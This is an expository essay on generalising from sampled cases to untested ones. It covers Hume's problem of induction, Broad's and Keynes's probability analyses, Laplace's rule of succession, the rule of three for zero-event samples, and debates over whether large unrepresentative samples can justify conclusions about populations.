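# Generalising from sampled cases to untested ones: counting, variety and unrepresentative samples

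## What it means to generalise from counted cases

Generalising from a sample means examining some members of a group and drawing a conclusion about others that nobody has examined. For example, a birdwatcher examines a thousand ravens, finds them all black, and concludes that ravens are black. Doctors reason the same way about a drug, and shoppers about a brand of kettle. Philosophers mostly ask what entitles anyone to draw such conclusions, while statisticians mostly ask how to choose the cases and how far to trust the result.

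The *population* is all the cases the conclusion is about, examined or not. In the raven inference, that is every raven, including the dead ones and those that have not hatched. The *sample* is the cases from the population that someone has examined. According to the entry *Sample* in Statistics Poland's glossary, someone measures the variables under study for each member of the sample and records the values. Here the property is blackness, and the general claim is that ravens are black. A *confirming case* is an examined case that has the property it should have if the general claim is true, so the birdwatcher has a thousand of them. *Enumerative induction* is the inference that a property found in the examined cases holds, in the same proportion, in the population. If 950 of the thousand ravens had been black, the birdwatcher would have concluded that about 95 per cent of all ravens are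 black.

### Three conclusions from one sample

The thousand ravens might support the conclusion that the next raven will be black, that most ravens are black, or that all ravens are black. A single white raven would refute the claim about all ravens but not the claim about most ravens, and it would refute the prediction about the next raven only if it were the next one observed. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad named the three inferences in *The Principles of Problematic Induction* (1928): "eduction" for the next case, "statistical generalization" for a proportion, and "nomic generalization" (nomic meaning law-like) for all cases.

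An artificial example shows how far apart the three can lie. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability*, imagined a bag of $n$ counters from which someone draws $m$, putting none back, and finds them all white. Assume that the hand is as likely to touch any counter in the bag as any other, that nothing else alters the contents, and that before the first draw every possible number of white counters, from 0 to $n$, is equally probable. Then

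$$P(\text{next is white}) = \frac{m+1}{m+2}, \qquad P(\text{all are white}) = \frac{m+1}{n+1}.$$

A bag holds a million counters, and the thousand drawn so far are all white. If every possible number of white counters was equally probable at the start, the probability that the next counter is white is 99.9 per cent. The probability that all million are white is only about 0.1 per cent, but the probability that at least 99 in every 100 are white is above 99.99 per cent. Broad later rejected the assumption of equal starting probabilities, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It is safer to conclude that the claim about all the counters can never be more probable than either of the others, because if all the counters are white, then the next one is white and so are most of them.

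People often use the proportion to draw a conclusion about the next case. They infer from the sample that most ravens are black, and then that the next raven is probably black. The second step is a *statistical syllogism*, the inference from "most Fs are G" and "this is an F" to "this is probably G". It goes from the population to a single case, whereas enumerative induction goes from single cases to the population. It also requires that the reasoner know nothing special about the case, so someone who has heard that the next raven is an albino can no longer rely on what most ravens are like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a rival view, held in different versions by John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap, on which the general claim is unnecessary and the basic inference goes straight from the examined cases to the next one.

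### Reasoning without a mechanism

A person can argue in any of these ways without knowing why ravens are black. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume observed that the senses reveal the colour, weight and consistency of bread but not the qualities that make it nourishing, which he called its "secret powers". People who have eaten bread still expect the next similar loaf to nourish them. Broad included this ignorance in his definition of the inferences he was studying, in which the reasoner sees no necessary connection between being an S and being P. When someone does see one, the examined cases no longer serve as premises. Measuring a hundred triangles may prompt a pupil to see why the angles must add up to two right angles, but the pupil's proof does not rest on those measurements. The arguments about ravens and bread have no such proof,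 so any fault in how the reasoner came by the cases directly affects the conclusion.

Such an inference can also fail when every premise is true and nobody has been careless. Europeans who had seen only white swans wrongly concluded that all swans are white, because there are black ones in Australia. Broad concluded in 1918 that the conclusion of an induction has to be a statement of probability. If "all observed swans are white" validly led to "all swans are white", a valid argument could lead from a true premise to a false conclusion, which is impossible. The evidence can instead support the statement that, relative to these observations, it is highly probable that all swans are white. The first black swan shows that not all swans are white, but in Broad's view the earlier estimate remains true relative to the earlier evidence and merely stops being of practical importance.

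### Hume's problem and a narrower question

Hume asked what reasoning leads us from the fact that bread has nourished us to the conclusion that the next loaf will too. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, a principle usually called the uniformity of nature. An argument for that principle must rest on either pure reasoning or experience. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it, including the argument that induction will keep working because it has worked so far. Hume did not recommend giving up induction, which he attributed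 to custom, or habit, rather than reasoning.

Philosophers have never agreed on an answer. Some try to establish by pure reasoning the weaker conclusion that the next loaf will probably nourish, for instance by starting from the mathematical fact that most large samples match their population. Others defend an argument from experience, or deny that a belief needs such an argument to be justified. Many accept that the problem has no solution.

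Hume's problem applies to every induction, sensible or silly, so it leaves open the narrower question of what makes one induction better than another. Hume plainly thought this question had an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) contains eight rules for judging causes and effects, with hardly a trace of scepticism in them. Hume also left a puzzle about the number of instances. Eggs look alike, yet nobody who has tasted one expects them all to taste the same. We become confident only after a long run of uniform trials, and Hume could not see what a hundred instances add if none of them differs from the first. The economist John Maynard Keynes later replied that useful instances do differ.

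Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrate the narrower question: everyone seated on a certain bus is moving north, and everyone seated on it was born on a prime-numbered day of the month. Suppose an observer has checked forty passengers on each point and found no exception. The two inferences to the forty-first passenger have the same form and the same number of confirming cases, but the one about direction is as safe as such inferences get, while the one about birthdays is close to worthless.

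A premise shared by all inductions, such as the uniformity of nature, cannot explain why some inductions make their conclusions more probable than others do. Broad made this point in the second part of *The Relation Between Induction and Probability* (1920). If every induction were a syllogism with that one general premise, any two inductions from equally careful observations would have equally probable conclusions, which Broad called preposterous. A more elaborate principle that graded inductions by the number and variety of their cases would escape the objection, but then only the grading would be of interest. The rule of enumerative induction, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, likewise leaves the grading open. It allows the step from observed As to all As when no exception has turned up and "the evidence is enough and variable", but does not specify how much is enough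 or what has to vary.

### Representative samples

One answer to the narrower question is that a good sample resembles its population. Here, a *representative sample* is one in which the property occurs in nearly the same proportion as in the population. Statistics Poland's *Representative sample* defines the term similarly, by the structure of the sample with respect to the variables under study. Other statisticians doubt that the term has a settled meaning. Andrew Gelman (2023), replying on a blog to a reader who asked for the definition, wrote that there was probably no formal one, and that whether a sample is representative depends on what someone means to use it for. Defining the term for one property at a time partly addresses this doubt. A thousand ravens caught at a rubbish tip may be representative in colour but, if young birds gather at tips, badly unrepresentative in age.

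The harder problem is that examining a sample cannot show whether it is representative. A survey designer commenting on Gelman's post objected to the phrase because it sounds like an endorsement of a particular set of cases, when sampling theory can justify only the procedure that produced them. The commenter quoted what the statistician Alan Stuart called the central paradox of sampling: examining a sample cannot reveal whether it is free from selection bias. An investigator can compare the sample with the population on known features, such as age or region, but comparing them on the property under study would require knowing the proportion that the sample was meant to reveal.

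Statisticians therefore rely on the procedure used to choose cases. A *random sample* is one drawn by a procedure that gives every case in the population a known chance of selection, which in this report is an equal chance unless stated otherwise. Because the definition covers only how cases are chosen, a random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. A haphazard sample can also happen to be representative, but Statistics Poland notes that random selection makes a representative sample more likely.

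### Broad's two difficulties

The birdwatcher did not draw a random sample of ravens, and could not have drawn one. Broad wrote in 1920 that induction by simple enumeration fails for two reasons. The examined cases are a vanishingly small fraction of all cases, and not every case had an equal chance of being examined.

When the ravens examined are a small fraction of the total, the general claim remains improbable even if the selection was fair. In the formula for "all are white", $m$ is the number of ravens examined and $n$ is every raven that has lived or will live. Doubling the sample from one thousand to two thousand, in a population of a million, raises the probability of the general claim from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Observing more ravens in the same way will never make the claim probable. But the formula for the next case does not contain $n$, so we can still predict the colour of one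 raven, or a few, from a small fraction. Broad therefore allowed induction a modest role in short-range prediction, provided the selection was fair.

With ravens it never is. Birds that hatch after the study ends had no chance of being in it, and neither did birds in places that no observer visits. In the bag, this would correspond to a rigid partition that the hand cannot pass, or to a bag much deeper than the arm is long. Broad worked out the cost. Suppose that the cases anyone could have examined all share some feature Q, as the swans known to Europeans shared the feature of living outside Australia. Let there be $\nu$ such cases, and let the selection be fair among them. The $m$ examined cases then make it probable to degree $(m+1)/(\nu+1)$ that all the reachable cases have the property. About the remaining $n-\nu$ cases they provide no information, so the probability that those all have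 it is only $1/(n-\nu+1)$. The general claim needs both, and its probability cannot exceed

$$\frac{m+1}{\nu+1}\times\frac{1}{n-\nu+1}.$$

Someone draws 40 counters from a bag of 100, and all 40 are white. If they could have reached every counter, the probability that all 100 are white is 41/101, or about 41 per cent. If they could have reached only 50, the probability is 41/51 × 1/51, or under 2 per cent, even though they have seen the same 40 white counters.

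Most people would be less strict than that calculation, which treats the reachable cases as no evidence about the others. Ravens beyond the mountains are still ravens, so it would be odd to start from complete ignorance about them. But any reason to expect the far ravens to resemble the near ones has to come from other knowledge about ravens, or about how colour varies in birds, because the count can't provide it.

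Unequal chances of being examined also threaten predictions about the next case, whereas the small fraction of cases examined did not. A raven that was alive throughout the study but that the birdwatcher had not yet met may have been as likely to be seen as any of the thousand, but one that hatches next spring could not have been seen at all. The problem is worse for events, because no future event had any chance of being examined. Someone who has watched metal expand on heating a thousand times could not have included tomorrow's heating among them.

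Broad drew from this two separate reasons for examining more cases. The first is to increase the fraction examined, which new cases do whether or not they resemble the old ones. The second is to come closer to a fair selection, which depends on how many different circumstances the cases come from. Suppose a birdwatcher who has observed a thousand ravens in one valley has time to add either five hundred more from there or twenty from another continent. The five hundred would increase the fraction more, but only the twenty could show whether ravens outside the valley are different.

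## What the number of confirming cases can show by itself

A birdwatcher who never leaves the valley can still count more ravens, and three results in probability theory measure how much the extra ravens support the general claim. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next case will conform, Keynes's formula gives the probability that the general claim is true, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the proportion of exceptions. Below, $n$ is the number of cases examined, all of them confirming, and $N$ is the number in the population (Broad wrote $m$ and $n$ for these).

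### The next case and the whole population

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that after $n$ confirming cases and no exceptions, the next case will conform with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. John Venn later named this the *rule of succession*. Broad arrived at the same formula for the next counter, although his bag was finite and Laplace imagined an endless supply. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) derives both this formula and Broad's formula for the whole bag from a single division. The derivation assumes, as Broad did, equal starting probabilities, known as an *even prior*.

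To follow the steps, imagine that someone shuffles $N$ unpainted counters and one red token into a row, then paints every counter to the left of the token white and every counter to its right black. The token is equally likely to land in any of $N+1$ positions, so every number of white counters is equally probable, as the even prior requires. Now choose $n$ of the counters without regard to where they lie. Relative to those $n$, the token is equally likely to come first, second, and so on up to last, which makes $n+1$ possibilities. All $n$ counters are white only if the token comes last, and the probability of that is $1/(n+1)$. By the same reasoning, the probability that $n+1$ chosen counters are all white is $1/(n+2)$, and for the whole bag it is $1/(N+1)$. Dividing by the probability of what the observer has already seen gives

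$$P(\text{next is white}) = \frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}, \qquad P(\text{all are white}) = \frac{1/(N+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{N+1}.$$

After a thousand white counters have been drawn from a bag of a million, the probability that the next counter is white is 99.9 per cent, but the probability that the whole bag is white is only 0.1 per cent. The general claim is much less probable because it requires all 999,000 remaining counters to be white. Each is very likely to be white if the earlier ones were, but the product of so many probabilities slightly below 1 is very small. The chance that even the next 1,001 counters are all white is exactly one half. Broad (1944) explained the difference in another way. A long run of white suggests that the bag is either entirely or almost entirely white, and in both cases the next counter will probably be white. Predicting the next counter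 therefore doesn't require deciding between the two cases, but asserting the general claim does.

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of recorded history and put the odds at 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again the next day. Zabell calculates that, on the same assumptions, the probability that it will rise every day for another four thousand years is only 0.56. Later writers ridiculed Laplace's figure, usually without quoting his next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. He had calculated the odds for someone who knew only the number of past sunrises. In an early analysis of the same example, published in 1764, Richard Price made that ignorance explicit by imagining a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun set for the first time.

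### Exchangeability and the even prior

The argument about the row of counters works only if it makes no difference which counters the observer takes first. Cases are *exchangeable* when any sequence of results is as probable as the same results in a different order. If the counters are exchangeable, white, white, black is as probable as black, white, white. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson stated this assumption in 1924, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later built a theory of induction on it.

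Exchangeability has to cover the unexamined cases as well as the examined ones. A birdwatcher who suspects that ravens beyond the mountains are different cannot treat them as exchangeable with those in the valley. Zabell points out that sunrises also fail this condition. The sun is very unlikely to rise tomorrow and fail to rise the day after, but it is far less likely to fail to rise tomorrow and then rise the day after.

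Even when cases are exchangeable, a run of confirming ones can make the next less likely to conform. The cards in a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable. Suppose the first twenty are all red. The rule of succession gives a probability of 21/22, or about 95 per cent, that the next is red. But a player who knows the pack began with 26 red and 26 black cards will put it at 6/32, or about 19 per cent. The rule gives the wrong answer because it assumes an even prior, which is incompatible with what the player knows about the pack.

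For a series that could continue indefinitely, the choice of prior affects predictions less. De Finetti proved that if the cases are exchangeable, then after enough of them, people with very different starting probabilities will expect future cases to conform in nearly the proportion observed so far, unless they ruled out that proportion from the start.

The probability of the general claim depends much more on the prior. For a bag of a million counters, an even prior treats every possible number of white counters as equally likely, so "all are white" has a probability of one in 1,000,001 before the first draw. Seeing $n$ white counters multiplies that probability by only $n+1$, so the claim stays improbable unless the sample is a large part of the bag. Many philosophers took this result as a fatal objection to explaining induction by probability. Zabell replies that the even prior is not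 neutral, since it treats the general claim as almost certainly false. In 1919 Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed reserving a fixed share of the prior probability for "all" and "none", which removes the difficulty but leaves open how large that share should be.

### Keynes's formula

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, left the starting probability open and asked what the cases would add to it. Let $p_0$ be the probability of the general claim before anyone examines a case, and let $q_n$ be the probability that $n$ cases would all conform even if the claim were false. If the claim is true, the $n$ cases are certain to conform, so this possibility contributes $p_0$ to the total probability of what the observer saw. If the claim is false, they conform with probability $q_n$, which contributes $q_n(1-p_0)$. The probability of the claim after $n$ confirming cases is the first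 contribution as a share of the total:

$$p_n = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + q_n(1-p_0)}.$$

Suppose the claim that all ravens are black starts with a probability of 1 per cent and that, if it is false, each raven examined has a 90 per cent chance of being black, independently of the others. Then $q_n$, the probability that $n$ ravens would all be black if the claim were false, is $0.9^n$. Ten black ravens raise the claim's probability to only 2.8 per cent, but 44 raise it to about a half and 100 to 99.7 per cent. If each raven had a 50 per cent chance of being black when the claim was false, seven would raise it above one half. The number of cases therefore affects the claim's probability only by changing $q_n$. Broad made the same observation about scientific hypotheses in 1918, that a successful prediction supports a hypothesis more strongly the less probable it would have been without the hypothesis.

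The formula also shows how much of Broad's pessimism came from the even prior. If "all are white" instead starts with a probability of 1 per cent for the bag of a million counters, and the other 99 per cent is spread evenly over the remaining possibilities, then $q_n$ for a thousand draws is about 1 in 1,000. The same thousand white counters then raise the probability of the general claim to about 91 per cent.

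Keynes gave two conditions under which the probability of a general claim approaches certainty as confirming cases accumulate. First, the claim must start with a probability above zero. Second, if the claim is false, the probability that the next case conforms, given that all the earlier ones did, must always be below 1 by at least some fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Then $q_n$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. In the first raven example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Keynes allowed both conditions to take effect only after some number of cases, provided that support for the starting probability came from elsewhere. For example, the count of sunrises can support the claim that the sun will rise every morning for the next million years only if we already have some reason to give that claim a probability above zero, and some reason to think that the sun might not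 rise tomorrow if the claim is false.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With an endless supply of counters and an even prior over the alternatives to "all are white", each white counter makes the next one more likely to be white, even assuming the general claim is false. The second condition then fails, but $q_n$ still falls slowly towards zero, as $1/(n+1)$. Raising the claim's probability from 1 per cent to 99.7 per cent would take more than 30,000 counters instead of 100.

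Confidence can also level off. Suppose the birdwatcher stays in one valley and that, if the general claim is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that all the exceptions live elsewhere, so that every raven in the valley is black. Otherwise each raven has a 90 per cent chance of being black, as before. Then $q_n$ never falls below 0.05, however many ravens the birdwatcher adds.

| Black ravens examined | Probability of the claim if each raven is an independent test | Probability of the claim with a 5 per cent chance that the exceptions all live elsewhere |
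|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 44 | 51% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | above 99.99% | 16.8% |

The last 900 ravens add nothing visible because the first hundred had already made them predictable. After seeing a hundred black ravens in the valley, the birdwatcher should be almost sure that the next one there will be black, whether or not ravens elsewhere are. Keynes proved that each new confirming case divides the probability of the claim by the probability, on the evidence so far, that the case would conform. A case that was almost certain to conform therefore barely raises the claim's probability, and one that was certain to conform doesn't raise it at all. Keynes also used this result to answer Hume's puzzle about the hundred instances and to explain why he valued variety above number.

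Keynes thought that the starting probability usually comes from analogy, meaning the likeness between the cases in question and things we already know about. He rejected the logician William Stanley Jevons's proposal to treat any unexamined hypothesis as equally likely to be true or false. Keynes concluded that counting cases is a last resort in an advanced science, although it may be the only method available at the beginning of an inquiry. His formula is harder to use than it looks, because an investigator who knows too little to do anything but count will rarely know enough to put a figure on $p_0$ or $q_n$.

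### The rule of three

Doctors often need a limit on how frequently a drug causes harm, rather than the probability that it never does. The rule of three provides one without any starting probability. It assumes $n$ independent random draws, in each of which the chance of an exception is the same unknown rate $p$. The probability of drawing no exceptions is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability at 5 per cent and solve:

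$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and from the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. For a thousand draws, the approximation gives 0.3 per cent and the exact formula 0.299 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the approximation for samples above thirty, and addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The limit falls as the sample grows but never reaches zero. If a thousand ravens drawn at random from a population of a million are all black, the rule still allows for almost 3,000 in the population that are not.

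A record with no bad outcomes can still be weak evidence of safety. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. For 167 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. The limit would fall to the old agent's rate only after 2,000 patients without a reaction.

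The "95 per cent confidence" attached to such a limit describes how often the method succeeds. If the true exception rate were 0.3 per cent or higher, at most about 5 in 100 random samples of 1,000 cases would contain no exceptions. An investigator who always calculates limits this way, using the corresponding formula for samples that do contain exceptions, will therefore set the limit too low at most 5 times in 100.

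After a particular clean record, the probability that the rate is below the limit need not be 95 per cent. Suppose a factory has a hundred machines, one that never makes a faulty part and 99 that make faulty parts at random at a rate of 1 per cent. An inspector picks a machine at random, checks 300 of its parts and finds no fault. The rule of three puts the fault rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But each of the 99 faulty machines had a 4.9 per cent chance of passing the same inspection. Keynes's formula, with $p_0 = 0.01$ and $q_n = 0.049$, gives a probability of only 17 per cent that the inspector has picked the perfect machine, and so 83 per cent that the fault rate is 1 per cent. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* mistakenly explains the rule as a statement about 95 out of every 100 studies that found no cases. In the factory,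 about 83 of every 100 inspections that found no fault would involve a machine with the 1 per cent rate.

The mistake would be harmless with an even prior over all possible rates, because the rate would then have a 95 per cent probability of being below about $3/(n+1)$. A different prior can give a very different bound. Winkler and colleagues used what radiologists knew about the old contrast agent to choose a prior for the new one, with an average risk of 0.15 per cent and a 95 per cent probability that the risk was below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 patients, the risk had a 95 per cent probability of being below 0.11 per cent, compared with the 1.8 per cent bound from the rule of three.

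They also warn against using the limit as an estimate. One of them, James Smith, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate would have put her chance of having the disorder below 2 per cent, while using the observed rate of zero would have put it at 100 per cent. Their own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, put it at about 5 per cent. Choosing a high false-positive rate to be cautious would therefore have made a serious illness seem less likely than it was.

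### How the cases entered the count

All three results treat $n$ as the number of separate cases. Broad noted that an observer might see the same crow several times and count it as several crows, making the true $n$ smaller than the recorded one. The results also assume that any exception would have been recognised as one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harmful effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A trial that follows patients for a week provides little evidence about harm that takes a year to appear.

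Above all, the cases must be drawn from the population the conclusion is about, by a method that does not favour confirming ones. If a thousand ravens are drawn at random from one valley, the rule of three limits the proportion of exceptions in that valley only. In Keynes's formula, the method of collection affects $q_n$. If a collector discards every exception, the $n$ cases that remain are certain to conform whether the claim is true or false, so $q_n$ is 1 and $p_n$ equals $p_0$ however large the collection grows.

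Keynes took an example from Jevons in which a true generalisation and a false one have the same number of confirming cases. The numbers 5, 15, 35, 45, 65 and 95 all end in five and are divisible by five. The numbers 7, 17, 37, 47, 67 and 97 all end in seven and are prime. Each list contains six confirming cases and no exceptions, so for each the rule of succession would give a probability of 7/8 that the next number conforms. Keynes argued that if the evidence for the two generalisations were alike, they would deserve equal confidence, even though only the first is true. But Jevons's second list leaves out 27, 57, 77 and 87, none of which is prime.

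## Why a large sample usually resembles its population

Jevons's list of primes misleads because it contains only the numbers that fit. But nearly all the large samples that could be taken from a population resemble it, as a matter of arithmetic. Two philosophers tried to justify induction on that basis: the American Donald Cary Williams in *The Ground of Induction* (1947) and the Australian David Stove in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). Their argument has three steps.

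1. Of all the large samples that could come from a finite population, most are representative of it.
2. This is a large sample from that population.
3. Therefore this sample is probably representative.

If 95 per cent of the ravens in the sample are black, then probably about 95 per cent of all ravens are. The third step is a statistical syllogism about samples instead of single cases. Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend the argument by comparing it with drawing a ball from a barrel of a hundred, 99 of them red. Someone who knows nothing else should be 99 per cent confident of drawing a red one. Williams imagined a far bigger barrel holding every possible sample of a given size. An investigator who collects a thousand ravens has in effect drawn one sample from that barrel, and most of the samples in it are representative.

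Unlike Laplace and Keynes, Williams and Stove did not start from a probability for the general claim. They also hoped to escape Hume's dilemma. Hume had recognised only two kinds of argument, pure reasoning to a certain conclusion and reasoning from experience to a probable one. According to *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, Stove thought that pure reasoning could also lead to a probable conclusion, and he tried to supply such an argument.

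### Counting the possible samples

The first step is easiest to check with a small barrel. Suppose it holds 95 white balls and 5 black ones, and a sample counts as representative if its share of white balls is within 5 percentage points of the barrel's 95 per cent. About 92 per cent of all samples of ten are representative, and about 97 per cent of samples of thirty. Every sample of fifty is representative, because an unrepresentative one would need at least six black balls and there are only five.

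Campbell and Franklin's larger example is a barrel of 100,000 balls, a third of them blue, a third yellow and a third black. The number of different samples of 1,000 that someone could take from it has 2,431 digits. Their average share of blue balls is one third, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the samples spread around that average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

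where $p$ is the true share of blue, $n$ is the size of the sample and $N$ is the size of the population. Here it comes to about 1.5 percentage points. In large samples, about 95 per cent of the possible shares lie within two standard deviations of the true one. Three percentage points is slightly more than two standard deviations, so about 96 per cent of the samples have a share of blue within 3 points of one third. The same is true of yellow and of black. At least 87 per cent of the samples are that close on all three colours at once.

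The size of the population appears only in the second factor, which is close to 1 unless the sample includes a large part of the barrel. Each draw has about a one-in-three chance of producing a blue ball however many balls the barrel holds, and the balls already drawn hardly change the mixture. With 10,000 balls in the barrel, 96.6 per cent of samples of 1,000 would be within 3 percentage points of the barrel's proportion of blue, and with a billion balls, 95.6 per cent would. Cutting the sample to 100 would bring the figure below half in either barrel. Halving the spread requires about four times as many draws.

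An investigator who is using the sample to find $p$ does not know what value to put into the formula. But the spread is greatest when $p$ is one half, and even then almost 95 per cent of samples of 1,000 are within 3 points of the true share. The first step therefore holds whatever the true share is. Stove set a stricter standard, that 99 per cent of samples should be within 1 point, and used samples of 250,000. Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound, gives exactly that size, but a closer calculation shows that about 17,000 would be enough.

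If the conclusion is about a proportion, these figures remove the first of Broad's two difficulties, which is that only a tiny fraction of ravens has been examined. The critics of Williams and Stove concentrated on the second, which is that some ravens are more likely to be examined than others.

### Mountain ravens and a sealed room

Alice Ambrose and Frederick Will, reviewing Williams in 1948, objected that even if most possible samples resemble the population, that is no reason to expect ours to, unless each possible sample was equally likely to be drawn. Reviewers of Stove repeated the objection in 1987. One of them, Marcus Giaquinto, imagined that a high proportion of ravens are not black, but that these live in remote places, are hard to spot and look like another species. Most possible large samples of ravens would still be representative, but the samples birdwatchers actually collect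 would contain too many black ravens. Another reviewer, M. B. Brown, added that any evidence that our observations are a fair sample would itself be inductive, so using it to justify induction would be circular, as Hume argued.

The third step can go wrong. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes a partitioned urn with 999 white balls in one compartment and one black ball in the other. Someone about to draw from the black ball's compartment can truthfully say that 99.9 per cent of the balls in the urn are white and that the next ball will come from the urn. If they know about the partition, they should still expect a black ball. Both sides accept this, because a statistical syllogism requires the reasoner to know nothing special about the case. They disagree about someone who does not know whether there is a partition.

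The computer scientist Bipin Indurkhya argued in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction* (1990) that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption of randomness. In his main example, which Campbell and Franklin discuss, a sealed room contains a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes a ball out through a slot, and the observer looks at it and hands it back. After 3,000 rounds, the ball shown has been black 95 per cent of the time. Indurkhya thought that no rational person would conclude that about 95 per cent of the balls in the room are black, since the person inside might be using just two balls, one of each colour.

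### Does the investigator need a reason to trust the sample?

Campbell and Franklin reply that the critics have the burden of proof the wrong way round. An investigator can trust a sample without evidence that it is fair, as long as there is no more than negligible reason to think it unfair. If a reliable witness says that the top layer of the barrel is mostly blue, someone who has drawn from the top should stop trusting the sample. Without such a report, drawing from the top is as good as any other method. Campbell and Franklin also imagine a dog that fetches a ball from the barrel of 99 red balls. If we know someone has trained it to avoid red, we should not expect a red ball. But the mere possibility of such training is no reason for doubt, since the dog could equally have learned to avoid yellow or blue.

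Campbell and Franklin apply the same rule to the sealed room. They think people hesitate there because they suspect a trick, which is a positive reason. A more ordinary reason is that whoever filled the room may have tipped in the white balls first and the black ones afterwards, leaving mostly black balls near the slot. Indurkhya had tried to remove the suspicion by replacing the person with a machine. Campbell and Franklin are not sure that an observer should hesitate over the machine, but say that anyone who does must still find the arrangement suspicious.

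This explains the example well, but it also makes the rule hard to test, because almost any story in which a sample seems untrustworthy will contain some detail that counts as a reason for suspicion. The two sides may also differ little in practice. Campbell and Franklin suspect that Giaquinto's raven case persuades people because they already know that birds' colour can vary with where they live. But a real birdwatcher knows that too, and so has some reason for caution even under Campbell and Franklin's rule.

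Campbell and Franklin's most general argument compares two inferences. A defender of random sampling reasons that most large samples drawn at random are representative, that this is a large sample drawn at random, and that it is therefore probably representative. Campbell and Franklin remove "drawn at random" from both premises. The resulting inference has the same form, so they argue that it is good if the first one is.

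The inferences have the same form, but "most" counts different things in them. Random drawing delivers every possible sample equally often, so "most" describes how often it delivers a representative one. Without random drawing, "most" describes only the share of possible samples that are representative, and nobody could collect the great majority of possible samples, such as those that include one raven from each century. People collect samples from accessible places and recent times, and we cannot infer what share of these are representative from the share among all possible samples alone. Campbell and Franklin would say that we should apply the overall share to accessible samples if we have no reason to think them unusual. The dispute is therefore about whether samples are equally probable when we have no reason to expect one rather than another.

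### Ignorance of bias and knowledge of fairness

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* proves that the inference works if the investigator has excellent reasons to believe that any given representative sample was just as likely to turn up as any given unrepresentative one. This condition is weaker than requiring a random draw. For example, a tube holds 100 white balls in single file, and someone picks a position by drawing a number from a hat and paints the ball there black. An observer who always takes the ball at the left-hand end makes no random choice, but the probability that this ball is white is still 99 per cent, because chance decided which ball was painted.

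The observer with the tube *knows* how the black ball got its position. The same work describes a philosopher who lands on the newly discovered planet Yog, collects 250,000 of its more than a million birds, and knows nothing about the rest. To treat representative and unrepresentative samples as equally likely, the philosopher has to rely on the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the principle can be applied in several ways. The philosopher might imagine a demon who has arranged for the sample to be unrepresentative and, with no evidence either way, give the demon a probability of one half. The probability that the sample is representative would then be at most one half. Even a 2 per cent probability for the demon would keep it below the 99 per cent that Stove wanted.

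Even without the demon, a larger sample does not remove the risk of bias. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something about the way birds come into view has made the sample unrepresentative. The probability that it is representative then cannot exceed 90 per cent, whether it contains a thousand birds or a million. Campbell and Franklin are right that an investigator can ignore bare possibilities, but knowing nothing about how a sample arose does not show that the chance of bias is small.

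The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce had attacked reasoning from ignorance sixty years before Williams wrote. In *A Theory of Probable Inference*, Peirce (1883) took an example from the mathematician George Boole, in which an event has four opportunities to occur. Someone who knows nothing about the event might treat every possible number of occurrences, from none to four, as equally probable. If it occurs the first three times, the probability that it will occur the fourth time is then 4/5, as in Laplace's rule. Or they might treat each of the 16 possible sequences of occurrence and non-occurrence as equally probable. The probability of a fourth occurrence is then 1/2, whatever happened the first three times. Ignorance gives no reason to prefer one starting point to the other. In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), Peirce was equally strict about the order in which cases arrive. If every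 second case has the property, the ordinary calculations of chance do not hold. He said that the reasoner must have sufficient assurance that there is no such pattern, and that merely being unaware of one isn't enough.

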